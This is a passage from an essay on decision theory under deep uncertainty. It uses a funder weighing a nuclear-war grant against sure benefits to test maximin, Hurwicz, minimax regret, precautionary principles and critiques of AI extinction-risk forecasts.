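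Awkwardly, this rule lets an option nobody chooses change the ranking of the others. Suppose the rival is a health programme worth 3,000 lives. The funder's greatest regret is 3,000 if she makes the grant and 5,000 if she funds the programme, so the grant ranks first. Now suppose she could also fund a vaccine that will take decades to develop and will save 6,000 people if there is no catastrophe in the meantime, which makes it worth 6,000(1 − *p*) lives. Her greatest regret from the grant rises to 6,000, because if the probability is 0 she could have had the vaccine. Her greatest regret is still 5,000 from the health programme, and it is 8,000 from the vaccine. The health programme now ranks first, although she has learned nothing new about the programme, the grant or the catastrophe.

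Maximin expected value ranks options only by their worst expected value, which many people find too pessimistic. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951, in which the funder gives weight α to an option's worst expected value and 1 − α to its best. When α is 1, the rule is the same as maximin expected value. (Buchak's version puts α on the best case, so its α corresponds to 1 − α here.)

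For the grant, the weighted total of deaths is 8,000,000,000α − 8,000α. For the rival it is 8,000,000,000α − *t*, since the rival saves its *t* lives whatever the probability is. The grant is better when 8,000α is greater than *t*, or in the general notation when

α > *t* / (*rL*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The funder needs a weight α above 1.25 in a million to rank the grant over the lobby, and above 2.5% to rank it over the nets. With a vacuous credence, α takes the place of *p* in an ordinary expected value calculation. A funder whose α is 1% will buy the nets and reject the lobby, as would someone who thinks the risk is 1%, and a funder whose α is 50% will choose as would someone who accepts Alexander's 50%.

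Her defenders can argue that she hasn't merely renamed a probability, because α describes how she feels about ignorance, whereas a probability describes what she believes about nuclear war. They can also point out that she needs very little pessimism. A colleague with the same vacuous credence would rank the lobby first only by putting more than 99.9998% of the weight on the best case, and hardly anyone is that optimistic. I think this is a real advantage over expected value, because she can defend the ranking by appeal to an attitude nearly everybody shares. But if α isn't a belief about nuclear war, she has no obvious reason to use a different α for other threats.

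### Two urns

The best evidence that people dislike unknown odds comes from an experiment that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described. Two urns each hold 100 balls that are either black or red. Urn A has 50 of each, and nobody tells you the mixture in urn B. You choose an urn, bet on a colour, and win $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is the colour you named. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A.

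No precise credence fits these choices. Someone who prefers betting on black from urn A to betting on black from urn B seems to think that black from urn B has a probability below one half. The same person seems to think the same about red from urn B, but the two probabilities must add up to one. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, nevertheless held that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately and don't want to change. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

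In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, people have too little information about urn B to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. If black could have any probability from 0 to 1, that value is $0 for a bet on either colour from urn B and $50 for a bet on urn A.

They support the rule with a theorem about preferences. Its most distinctive assumption is that if you like two bets equally, you like a mixture of them at least as much. Mixing can be appealing because if you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to back from urn B, your chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn contains. Anyone who satisfies this assumption and some more familiar ones, such as consistency in ranking, chooses as if by maximin expected value over some set of probabilities. But that set is derived from the person's choices. The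 theorem doesn't show that the funder's set should run from 0 to 1, or that she should apply the rule to whatever set her evidence leaves open.

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) come closer to her problem in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. They start from a ranking that, much like maximality, requires unanimity across a set of probabilities, and ask how someone who has to decide might fill the gaps. They consider two conditions. The first is that she keeps every ranking that holds under all the probabilities. The second, which they call caution, is that she takes a guaranteed result over an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is better under every probability. They prove that, given some standard assumptions, a person who meets both conditions fills the gaps by maximin expected value over the same set.

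Neither funding the grant nor painting the lobby guarantees a particular number of deaths, so the agnostic compares each with a guaranteed death toll. Under the cautious rule, painting the lobby is only as good as a guaranteed 7,999,999,999.99 deaths, and funding the grant is only as good as a guaranteed 7,999,992,000. The grant's equivalent toll is lower, so she ranks it first.

This ranking may not be the kind she wanted. Gilboa and colleagues call a choice objectively rational if you can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince you that it is wrong. A ranking that rests on caution is only subjectively rational. A colleague who picked a probability of one in a billion from the set would also keep every ranking on which all the probabilities in the set agree, and he would paint the lobby. She couldn't show him that he was wrong unless he accepted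 caution, which Gilboa and colleagues describe as a much more demanding condition than keeping those unanimous rankings.

Some philosophers argue that ambiguity aversion is especially appropriate in moral choices. Jabarian (2019), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, discusses Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve's view that facing unknown odds is itself a burden on a person. On their view, if Ann will go blind without treatment, a drug with a known 50% chance of curing her gives her a better prospect than a new drug whose chance of working is unknown.

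Jabarian's objection uses a two-dose treatment that works if two balls drawn from an urn, with the first put back, have the same colour. One urn has 50 balls of each colour, so its chance of success is one half. The other has an unknown share *q* of black balls, so its chance is *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is never below one half and reaches 1 when all the balls are the same colour. A doctor who avoids the second urn because its mix is unknown therefore makes the wrong choice. Maximin expected value does slightly better, but it still ranks the urns equally, because the lowest possible chance of success is one half for both.

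### Deaths in the world, or lives her money saves

All this assumes that the funder counts deaths in the world. If she instead counts the lives her money saves, compared with doing nothing, maximin expected value gives the opposite answer. The grant saves between zero and 8,000 lives, so its worst case is a probability of 0, at which it saves nobody. Painting the lobby is worth 0.01 of a life at every probability, so by this rule she should paint it.

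| Rule, with a vacuous credence | What the funder counts | The grant beats any rival worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected value | Deaths in the world | 8,000 lives |
| Maximin expected value | Lives her money saves | Nothing |
| Hurwicz | Deaths in the world | 8,000α lives |
| Hurwicz | Lives her money saves | 8,000(1 − α) lives |
| Minimax regret | Either | 4,000 lives |

The two ways of counting give different answers because the grant does the most good when catastrophe is most likely. Minimax regret avoids this problem because it compares options at the same probability, so the deaths that happen whatever the funder does cancel out. A Hurwicz funder is affected only if her α is fairly extreme. With any α between 2.5% and 97.5%, she ranks the grant above the nets on both ways of counting.

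In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that a benevolent person should care about how the world goes, and only indirectly about the difference they make to it. They imagine Jon, who can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Jon hopes it is severe because he would then save more lives, which clearly shows that something is wrong with his benevolence.

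Greaves and colleagues think many people reason a little like Jon when they prefer fighting poverty to preventing extinction and explain the preference as caution. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Greaves said that a person who wants to be certain of making a difference shouldn't work on extinction, because one person's contribution has a minuscule chance of changing the outcome. But ordinary risk aversion is about how things turn out, and it doesn't support that conclusion. Neither does aversion to ambiguity about how things turn out. With no grant, expected deaths could be anywhere from zero to 8 billion. The grant lowers the top of that range by 8,000, while the lobby leaves the range as wide as before.

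They also show that people who are averse to ambiguity in their own contributions can do worse as a group. Suppose Bussaba and Rochana each bet on one of Ellsberg's urns, and one ball is drawn from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball is black and Rochana if it is red. A winning bet saves 10 lives on the known urn and 10.5 on the unknown urn. If both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them wins, so together they are certain to save 10.5 lives. But if each thinks her chance of winning on that urn is between 40% and 60%, the lowest expected value of that bet is 4.2 lives, against 5 for the known urn. If both are cautious and count only the lives they personally save, they will choose the known urn and together save 10.

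Greaves and colleagues stop short of calling such preferences immoral. They suggest that people may want their own lives to be meaningful, which is understandable but different from benevolence. The forum post *Better difference-making views* is quite sympathetic to caution about one's own difference, but raises the concern that it leads to doing nothing at all. Almost any act could backfire, while doing nothing makes zero difference by definition. Under a strict version, the funder would keep her money because even paying for a painting job could lead to a painter being injured.

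A funder who wants fewer people to die should therefore count deaths in the world, but a cautious funder who does this may still not prefer the grant. Buchak also evaluates outcomes for the whole world, and finds that ambiguity aversion favours programmes with a steady, known benefit over "existential insurance", which makes a massive disaster less likely. In Buchak's toy example, the disaster is worth −100 and the steady programme adds 1 for sure. The insurance lowers the probability of disaster by about 0.01, so it also adds 1 on average. If the true reduction could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, the insurance adds between 0.5 and 1.5 on average, and a sufficiently cautious person prefers the sure 1.

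In Buchak's case the donor doesn't know how much the donation will reduce the danger, whereas the running example fixes that and leaves the probability of catastrophe unknown. A real funder usually knows neither. If she can't rule out that the grant removes none of the risk, then in the worst case catastrophe is certain and the grant is useless, and maximin expected value ranks painting the lobby first even when she counts deaths in the world. To avoid this, she has to be sure of a lower bound on the share of the risk that the grant removes, though the bound only has to be above 1.25 parts in a trillion.

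In Buchak's account, risk aversion has the opposite effect to ambiguity aversion. Someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes with known probabilities will prefer the insurance to the steady programme if the two have the same average benefit. If someone is averse to both risk and ambiguity, the choice depends on which aversion is stronger.

Buchak leaves open whose attitudes to risk and ambiguity should guide the decision. A donor might use her own, or those of the people she is trying to help, or there might be one correct attitude for everyone. Since many people dislike both risk and ambiguity, Buchak expects many of the possible answers to support some caution. Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects to the related argument that caution on behalf of future people should lead us to put less weight on preventing extinction, because humanity's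 survival carries serious risks of its own. Critics of work to prevent extinction can thus also appeal to caution, because if the worst case is a long and miserable future, a grant that helps humanity survive makes it more likely.

### The wizard applies for a grant

The main problem with all three rules is that nothing in the calculation depends on the threat being nuclear war once the funder has a vacuous credence. Suppose the wizard asks for $1 million and promises to remove a millionth of the risk that his own apocalypse kills everyone. If she has a vacuous credence about that too, his offer is worth 8,000 lives under maximin expected value and 8,000α under the Hurwicz rule. It beats the lobby and the nets by exactly as much as the grant does.

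Maximin expected value also tells the agnostic to make the grant even if buying the nets instead would certainly save 7,999 children. If the probability of catastrophe is one in a trillion, she has let them die to save an expected eight billionths of a life. She can correctly reply that she doesn't know the danger is that remote. But if her agnosticism is as thorough as she says, she doesn't know that the wizard's apocalypse is that remote either.

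Considering several threats together makes things worse for maximin expected value. Let *q* be the probability that some other danger kills everyone whether or not there is a nuclear war, and suppose the two dangers are independent. The grant then saves 8,000*p*(1 − *q*) lives, because preventing a war saves nobody if something else kills everyone anyway. If *q* could also be anything from 0 to 1, the worst case is that both disasters are certain. The grant then saves nobody, while people still enjoy the lobby, so the rule now ranks the lobby above the grant.

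She can restore the ranking by insisting that humanity has more than a 1.25-in-a-million chance of escaping the other danger. This is the same break-even probability, now used as a lower bound on the chance of surviving everything else. An unbounded agnostic about all catastrophes can't accept that bound, so under the rule that was supposed to put nuclear war first, she should choose the paint.

Defenders of these rules sensibly reply that nobody should apply them to every conceivable probability. The funder should first use her evidence to narrow the set of probabilities, and only then look for the worst case. Suppose she again gives the wizard less than one chance in a billion billion. His original $10 spell then saves at most eight billionths of a life in expectation, and $10 worth of paint is worth more than ten times that. If she also thinks the evidence leaves open a risk of nuclear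 war as high as 10%, the grant is worth 800 lives under maximin expected value, and she can rank it above both the lobby and the nets.

| Highest probability of nuclear war she leaves open | What the grant counts for, in lives | Better than the lobby? | Better than the nets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 800 | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 80 | Yes | No |
| 1 in a million | 0.008 | No | No |

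This works without a lower bound on the risk of war, since only the top of the range matters when she counts deaths in the world. Her set of probabilities can even include zero. So the cautious funder needs less than the funder who relies on expected value. But she has put an upper bound on the probability of the wizard's threat, and she must do the same for every other invented threat. She must also judge that the evidence doesn't put an equally low upper bound on the probability of nuclear war. Someone who says that nobody can put any bound on the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe has no way to treat nuclear war differently from the wizard's threat.

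The funder must also judge which probabilities the evidence rules out. Gilboa and colleagues accept that what counts as hard evidence is partly subjective, and compare deciding this to choosing how strict a statistical test should be. A stricter funder might lower the top of the range for war from 10% to 1% and buy the nets instead.

Ranking threats by the highest probability she can't exclude can also favour a threat because nobody has studied it. Researchers might have studied one danger carefully and put its probability at 5%, while nobody has studied another, which she thinks could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. If similar grants are available for both, maximin expected value favours the grant for the unstudied danger by about two to one, an advantage that investigating the danger could remove.

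A restricted set can also make a cautious funder change her mind in a way she could have predicted. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, study panels of experts who follow their shared view when they agree and the most pessimistic member when they don't. Suppose such a panel, advising on climate policy, knows there is a one-in-three chance that the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is low, but doesn't know how the remaining two-thirds divides between medium and high. One policy works if sensitivity is low or high, and another if it is medium or high.

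The second policy has a two-in-three chance of working however the probability is divided, while the first might have only a one-in-three chance, so the panel recommends the second. Then it learns that sensitivity isn't high. The first policy now has at least a one-in-three chance and the second might have none, so the panel switches to the first. If sensitivity had turned out to be high, both policies would have worked, so neither finding would have favoured the panel's original choice.

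Bastianello and colleagues propose enlarging the set of probabilities until such reversals disappear, which leaves more options incomparable under the unanimity rule. A funder whose set already includes every probability on every question avoids the reversals, but she still has no grounds for refusing the wizard.

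## Can reasons that use no probability supply the ranking?

The cautious funder has to distinguish nuclear war from the wizard's apocalypse, and most people would do that without using a probability. They would point out that missiles exist, that nobody could undo a nuclear war, or that the countries that built the weapons ought to deal with them. A funder who distrusts probabilities might hope to rank the grant above the lobby for reasons like these alone.

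### Nineteen heads in a row

Suppose she is sure that a nuclear war that kills everyone is more likely than nineteen heads in a row from a fair coin. The chance of nineteen heads is one in 524,288, or about 1.9 in a million, so she has accepted that figure as a lower bound on the probability of such a war, although she hasn't estimated anything and may have no figure in mind. The grant is then worth at least 0.015 of a life, so it ranks above the lobby.

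Nineteen heads in a row is the longest run that works, because the chance of twenty is just below the break-even probability. To rank the grant above the nets, she would have to judge the war more likely than five heads in a row, which has a chance of about 3.1%.

Comparing threats only with one another can help her choose between grants, but it can't establish that any grant should come before the lobby. She may be sure that nuclear war is likelier than a plague of runaway nanorobots, and that the nanorobots are likelier than the wizard's apocalypse. If similar grants are available for all three, she should fund the one against war. But the three risks could be one in a trillion, one in a quadrillion and something smaller still, in which case the lobby beats every grant. She needs to include at least one event whose chance she knows, such as a run of heads. That chance is then a lower bound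 on the probability of every threat she ranks above it.

So an unbounded agnostic has to refuse both to estimate the probability of nuclear war and to compare it with the probability of a run of heads. She must say she can't tell whether nuclear war is more likely than nineteen heads in a row, or than forty.

### Better safe than sorry

People who want to act without knowing the probabilities usually appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of principles that call for action against serious threats before anyone knows how probable they are. One famous version comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. It forbids governments to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

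This version requires very little of the funder. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that a person who takes no precautions still conforms to it, as long as she doesn't give scientific uncertainty as her excuse. So a funder who paints the lobby because she likes the colour doesn't violate it. The Rio version also covers only cost-effective measures, and she can't tell whether the grant is cost-effective without some idea of *p*.

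Stronger versions do require action. According to Turner and Hartzell, Neil Manson found the same three parts in all of them: a kind of damage, a standard of knowledge about what might cause it, and a remedy. Manson's "catastrophe principle" combines the worst damage with the lowest standard of knowledge. It requires us to take the precaution if an activity might, for all anyone knows, lead to catastrophe.

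Pascal's Wager has the same structure, with eternal suffering as the damage and Christian belief as the precaution. Manson can therefore turn the many-gods objection against the principle by arguing that, for all anyone knows, the precaution itself will bring about a catastrophe. Haller, in *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, welcomes the likeness and uses it to argue that self-interest alone gives us reason to be careful. But Haller's argument starts from models of global systems that predict catastrophe, so it assumes more than a bare possibility.

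The obvious fix is to require some evidence, but then someone has to decide how much. Turner and Hartzell call this the threshold problem. If the standard is too low, Manson's objection applies again, and a standard that is too high excludes the uncertain cases people wanted the principle to cover.

### Gardiner's four conditions

Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives a more careful answer, which draws on the philosopher John Rawls. Gardiner accepts maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, only when four conditions hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists these conditions, and the table applies them to the funder's choice.

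| Condition | Grant against the lobby | Grant against the nets |
|---|---|---|
| She has no usable probabilities | Yes, if she is an agnostic | Yes, if she is an agnostic |
| She cares relatively little about what she gives up by playing safe | Yes | No |
| The option she rejects could end unacceptably | Yes | Yes |
| The threat is realistic | To be settled | To be settled |

The second condition is a good idea because it explains, without a break-even probability, why the lobby is a silly rival and the nets are a serious one. The cautious rules of the last section made the agnostic put the grant ahead of saving thousands of children for certain, and this condition would have prevented this.

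Maximin works best when the cautious option guarantees something acceptable. Gardiner's example is insurance, which pays out if the house burns down. The grant, however, doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome, since everyone may still die after she makes it. If $1 million could end all danger of nuclear war, Gardiner's principle would rank that programme above the lobby, provided the threat is realistic. For the grant, she would have to use maximin expected value instead, and only when Gardiner's conditions are met.

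*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that the conditions do not fit our judgements about precaution, and that a handful of practices from navigation, which cannot be ranked from weaker to stronger, fit those judgements better.

### What makes a threat realistic?

The fourth condition has to exclude the wizard, and there are two ways to read it.

On one reading, a threat is realistic if its probability is above some low cut-off. Regulators routinely use such cut-offs. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, calls a test *de minimis* if it asks whether a probability is above or below a low threshold, and gives the example of American agencies that use one in a million for a person's added risk of cancer. If the funder used that figure, a realistic catastrophe would have a probability of at least one in a million, and the grant would be worth at least 0.008 of a life. This minimum is slightly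 below the lobby's value. A cut-off of two in a million would put the grant ahead, but only because the cut-off sets a lower bound on the probability.

The other reading concerns the kind of evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the bioethicist David Resnik thinks we should take reasonable measures against serious and plausible threats, and that he judges plausibility by criteria such as coherence, precedent, analogy and explanatory power. Resnik insists that a plausible threat needn't be even minimally probable, and that we may accept a threat as plausible while thinking it almost impossible. Nuclear war easily passes this test and the wizard fails it, without anyone giving a numerical probability for either.

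But if a plausible threat can be extremely improbable, plausibility can't show that the grant has the higher expected value. Suppose the funder ranks the grant first because the threat is plausible, then learns from a source she trusts completely that its probability is one in a billion. The missiles, the precedents and the models haven't changed, so the threat is as plausible as before. But she should now paint the lobby instead, since the grant's expected value is only 0.000008 of a life.

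Gardiner can accept this, because the funder now has a probability and the first condition no longer holds. But it does show that the evidence entitled her to take seriously the chance that the risk was high. The top of the range played that role for the cautious funder, so the second reading gives her the reason she needed to worry about war and not about wizards. She still has to choose by a cautious rule, and she can't claim to be an agnostic about everything. By ignoring the wizard's offer to save everyone for $10, she treats the chance that it is genuine as less than about one in 80 million billion, since otherwise the offer would be a better use of $10 than paint.

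### If nothing can outweigh it

A funder could instead decide that some outcomes are so bad that avoiding them always comes first. John (2007), in *How to take deontological concerns seriously in risk–cost–benefit analysis*, interprets the precautionary principle by dividing outcomes into good, normally bad and specially bad. If the funder counts the death of humanity as specially bad and gives absolute priority to making it less probable, no amount of paint can make up for even the smallest increase in the risk.

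This does supply the ranking and requires almost no knowledge. The break-even probability falls to zero, as it did with Pascal's infinite reward, so she only has to agree that a nuclear war is possible.

Under this rule, she can no longer trade the risk off against anything. She must also rank the grant above the nets, and she would have to rank it above the end of malaria even if the catastrophe had one chance in a trillion and the grant removed a trillionth of that chance. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves several results that show how hard it is to combine precaution with any trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Few people who call catastrophe the top priority have in mind a rule this strict, which would also govern the rest of her decisions. If the painters' van might delay a diplomat on the way to a summit, even that tiny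 effect on the risk of war would matter more than everything else about the lobby.

### A pistol and a banana

Possibility alone sometimes seems to be enough. Hansson (2004), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, describes a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him not to, because it might be loaded. Hansson thinks the visitor should listen, although there is no reason to believe the pistol is loaded.

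We find the pistol example persuasive because we have a rough idea of the odds, even though we'd struggle to put a figure on them. Suppose the visitor picked up a banana in the canteen instead, and somebody warned him that it might be loaded. He would lose as much fun by putting it down, and he would die just as surely if the warning were true. Yet nobody would listen, because everyone knows that bananas, unlike pistols, are never loaded.

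Hansson doesn't think that every possibility deserves attention. Almost anything we do could start a quarrel that ends in a war, so anybody can invent a dreadful consequence for any action. The paper, which is about nanotechnology, offers two tests for weeding out such arguments:

- The test of alternative effects asks whether the same action might just as well have an opposite effect that matters as much. Someone may object to nanotechnology because it could lead to brain implants that control people, but similar implants could give disabled people back the use of their limbs.
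- The test of alternative causes asks whether the effect is just as plausible without the action. Someone may support nanotechnology because it could make desalination cheap, but for all anybody knows the solution will come from biotechnology.

The wizard's offer fails the first test, because nothing suggests that his spell is more likely to prevent an apocalypse than to cause one. The grant passes both tests, but only because, by stipulation, it reduces the risk and painting the lobby doesn't. A real grant might fail, especially if it paid for a laboratory that could leak.

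Hansson presents the tests as a way to narrow the arguments down to a smaller number that people can then examine in detail. The tests don't determine how much a surviving possibility should count against a small sure benefit. They also don't avoid judgements of probability entirely. An argument fails if we can't tell which of two effects is more plausible. Hansson words the test this way because comparing degrees of plausibility would, arguably, let probabilities back in "through the backdoor." But the funder's own argument survives only if she judges that the grant is more likely to prevent a war than to provoke one.

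### None of the above

Perhaps the funder's real worry is about something nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) proposes a way to include such surprises without giving them a probability. Decision theory normally starts from a list of possible states of the world. Dominitz and Manski let a state be partly on the list, with a "degree of membership" from 0 to 1, and add a leftover state for everything nobody has described. Unlike probabilities, the degrees needn't add up to one.

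Nobody knows how well each option would do in the leftover state, so they suggest assuming a limit on how far apart two options could be there. They call this a bounded variation assumption and treat the precautionary principle as an example. In that case, one option looks better in every future we can describe but is open to bad surprises, and the other is safe. The safe option comes first if surprises could make it better by a large enough margin.

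For the funder, the ordinary future has a degree of membership of 1. In that future there is no catastrophe, and the lobby is better than the grant by 0.01 of a life. The leftover state has a degree of membership of *m*, and in it the grant is between 0 and 8,000 lives better than the lobby.

Dominitz and Manski extend two familiar rules to cases like this. One multiplies the benefit in each state by that state's degree of membership and adds up the results. Under this rule, the grant is certain to come out ahead only if *m* times its smallest possible advantage is more than 0.01, which never happens because that advantage is zero. If she insists that the smallest advantage is eight lives, the grant comes out ahead once *m* is above 0.125%. But that amounts to putting a lower bound of 0.1% on the risk of catastrophe in an undescribed future.

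The other rule is minimax regret, with each regret multiplied by the degree of membership. Her greatest regret is 0.01 if she makes the grant and 8,000*m* if she paints the lobby, so the grant wins when

*m* > 0.01 / 8,000,

or 1.25 in a million. This is the break-even probability again, although *m* isn't a probability. It measures how seriously she takes the idea that the truth is missing from her list, and most people could accept 1.25 in a million for that without hesitation.

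This may solve her problem, but she has to set *m* and both limits by judgement. The wizard's spell might also be useful in a future nobody has described, and only her limits can keep it from being ranked first. Evidence may not help her set *m* either. Under the first rule, Dominitz and Manski let data change the degrees of membership, much as data change probabilities. But under minimax regret, they have her choose a plan for responding to the data before she sees them, and the degrees don't change.

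### Mechanisms and last chances

The fullest attempt to say when we should act without a probability comes from climate policy. In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, Shue (2015) holds that we ought to act promptly when the possible losses are massive, the costs of prevention aren't excessive, and the threat reaches a "threshold likelihood." It does so if scientists understand the mechanism well and can see the conditions for it building up. One of Shue's examples is the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. Scientists know how carbon dioxide leads to melting, and the carbon dioxide is accumulating, but they can't say when the ice sheet will melt.

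Understanding a mechanism isn't enough, since everyone understands how a coin could land heads forty times in a row. The second part, seeing the conditions build up, matters more because it is evidence that the event is on its way, as thirty-five heads in a row would be. Shue acknowledges the role of probability, advising us to "ignore entirely questions of probability beyond a certain minimal level of likelihood" and requiring that the likelihood be "significant," even if nobody can make it precise. This is a vague lower bound, and observing the conditions build up is a reasonable way to establish it. A funder who looks at the arsenals, the missiles on alert and the past false alarms is doing the same thing.

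Shue also shows how a person can know what to do without knowing the odds. Imagine a placid man who never punches anybody unless they imply that he is getting fat. You can avoid a punch by not implying it, even if you don't know what else it takes to provoke him or how often the remark leads to a punch. Several climate disasters likewise seem to require a rise in carbon dioxide, so cutting emissions should help to prevent all of them. This is a good way to choose among precautions, but you'd still need some idea of how likely the harm is to decide how much to give up to prevent it.

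Irreversibility is supposed to make action more urgent. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change didn't consider the collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet likely this century. By 2014 researchers had found that the collapse was already under way and that nothing would stop it, although most of it would probably take another two or three centuries. Shue concludes that the last chance to prevent a disaster can pass unnoticed, long before the disaster happens.

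This is a strong reason not to wait for better evidence, and it can help the grant against the lobby a little. Suppose the grant is possible only now, the funder will get a second $1 million next year, and she has no use for the money besides the grant and the paint. If she makes the grant first, the theatre gets its paint a year late. If the delay removes a tenth of the paint's value, or 0.001 of a life, the break-even probability falls from 1.25 in a million to 1.25 in ten million. It falls further the less the delay matters, but it reaches zero only if the delay doesn't matter at all. Irreversibility doesn't help the grant against the nets, since a child's death from malaria is irreversible too.

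### Broken glass in the desert

Responsibility looks more promising, because a duty to fix problems you caused doesn't seem to depend on an expected value. Shue argues that if our emissions have been making intolerable dangers possible, we ought to rule out as many of those dangers as we can. This duty holds even if it is unfair that today's parents have to do more than their share because the grandparents did less. The parents have a legitimate complaint against the grandparents, but that doesn't cancel what they owe to later generations.

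Suppose the funder made her fortune from missile parts. She might think she owes the world a contribution towards preventing nuclear war, but doesn't owe anybody a freshly painted lobby. Her reason is about what she did, and she could hold it without any view about *p*.

Still, such duties seem to weaken as the danger becomes less likely. If you drop a bottle on the path to a school, you should go back and pick up the glass, even if you miss the start of a play. If you drop it in the middle of a desert where nobody walks, you don't have to. You are equally responsible for the glass in both places, and the difference is the chance that someone will step on it. A person who doesn't know whether she was near the school or in the desert probably ought to go back. But she is being cautious about a danger she thinks might be real, much like the funder in the last section.

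Responsibility also needs limits, because if contributing to a mere possibility of harm were enough, everyone would be responsible for everything. Turner and Hartzell, for example, ask whether shoppers who buy unlabeled genetically modified food are contributing to whatever harm it may do. And most funders didn't build any missiles, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

Some writers appeal instead to the rights of the people in danger. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Caney holds that if a policy will plausibly violate human rights, we must treat the violation as certain, provided that another policy would avoid it without violating anyone's rights. Her grant doesn't meet that condition, because it leaves 99.9999% of the risk in place.

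### Forecasts nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. One is to count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to human extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate from a model, as astronomers do with asteroids, but nobody has a comparable model of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgement, and they describe the resulting probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers."

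They illustrate this with a tournament from late 2022, in which AI experts and people with a strong forecasting record spent months trying to persuade each other. These are some of the forecasts for extinction caused by AI by 2100, with what the grant would be worth if it addressed that danger.

| Forecast | Risk | Lives the grant saves in expectation | Better than the lobby? | Better than the nets? |
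|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, high end | 12% | 960 | Yes | Yes |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 240 | Yes | Yes |
| AI experts, low end | 0.25% | 20 | Yes | No |
| Forecasting specialists, high end | 1% | 80 | Yes | No |
| Forecasting specialists, median | 0.38% | 30 | Yes | No |

The high and low ends are the 75th and 25th percentiles. The disagreement matters a great deal for the nets, but the lobby loses by a factor of 2,000 even on the lowest of these figures.

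The table omits the low end for the forecasting specialists because it is too close to zero to read on the tournament's graph. The essay's best argument concerns estimates this small. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% and another at one in a million. The grant beats the lobby on the first figure but not on the second. Narayanan and Kapoor show that you can't find out from the forecasters' records which of them to trust. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about a hundred million predictions to be 95% sure of seeing that the first is better under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

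A funder therefore can't get her lower bound just by trusting people with good records, since they may be people who never give a probability below 1%. She needs reasons to think that the risk isn't one in a million. People offer such reasons, as they do for nuclear war, but Narayanan and Kapoor find them speculative.

They object to using these forecasts in public policy because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept, and a guess does not provide one. They allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and a funder spending her own million is a private decision-maker.

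### Worth having anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that fit a range of estimates of the risk and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on developing AI because they think these would probably increase the danger. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high.

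Others have had the same idea. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "dual purpose" measures, such as climate policies that also reduce local pollution. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* recommends something similar, which it calls "deep agnosticism." It argues only that AI will bring rapid and dramatic change, that such change is hard to steer, and that the change could therefore go very badly. It favours peace, the rule of law, a deep understanding of the technology, and institutions that respond sensibly to surprises, without estimating how likely a bad outcome is.

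For the funder this works extremely well, at least against the lobby. Let *k* be the number of lives a grant saves if there is never any catastrophe. The break-even probability is then

*p\** = (*t* − *k*) / (*rL*),

and it reaches zero when *k* is as large as *t*. Suppose the grant pays for emergency radios that would help to prevent an accidental war, and that they also save one person a year from drowning. The grant now beats the lobby at every probability, including zero, so even an unbounded agnostic can rank it first. If the radios saved 150 people, the break-even probability against the nets would fall from 2.5% to 0.625%.

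But she ranks this grant above the lobby only because the radios prevent drownings. If they saved nobody from drowning, she would again have no reason to rank it higher, and if a swimming-safety programme saved more people for the same money, she couldn't say that the radios were better. She has found a sensible project to fund that also reduces a risk of war, but she hasn't shown that preventing war deserves to come first.

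### What a study is worth

If the problem is that nobody knows the probability, it seems natural to fund a study to find out. A funder can work out what the study is worth if she has some idea of what it might find.

Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that *p* is 10%, and that otherwise it is zero. Her overall probability is 0.1%, so the grant is worth eight lives and she will buy the nets. A perfect study would tell her which it is. If *p* turns out to be zero, she buys the nets as before and has learned nothing useful. If it turns out to be 10%, she makes the grant, which saves 800 lives instead of 200. The study is therefore worth

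0.01 × (800 − 200) = 6 lives,

or about $30,000 at the price of the nets.

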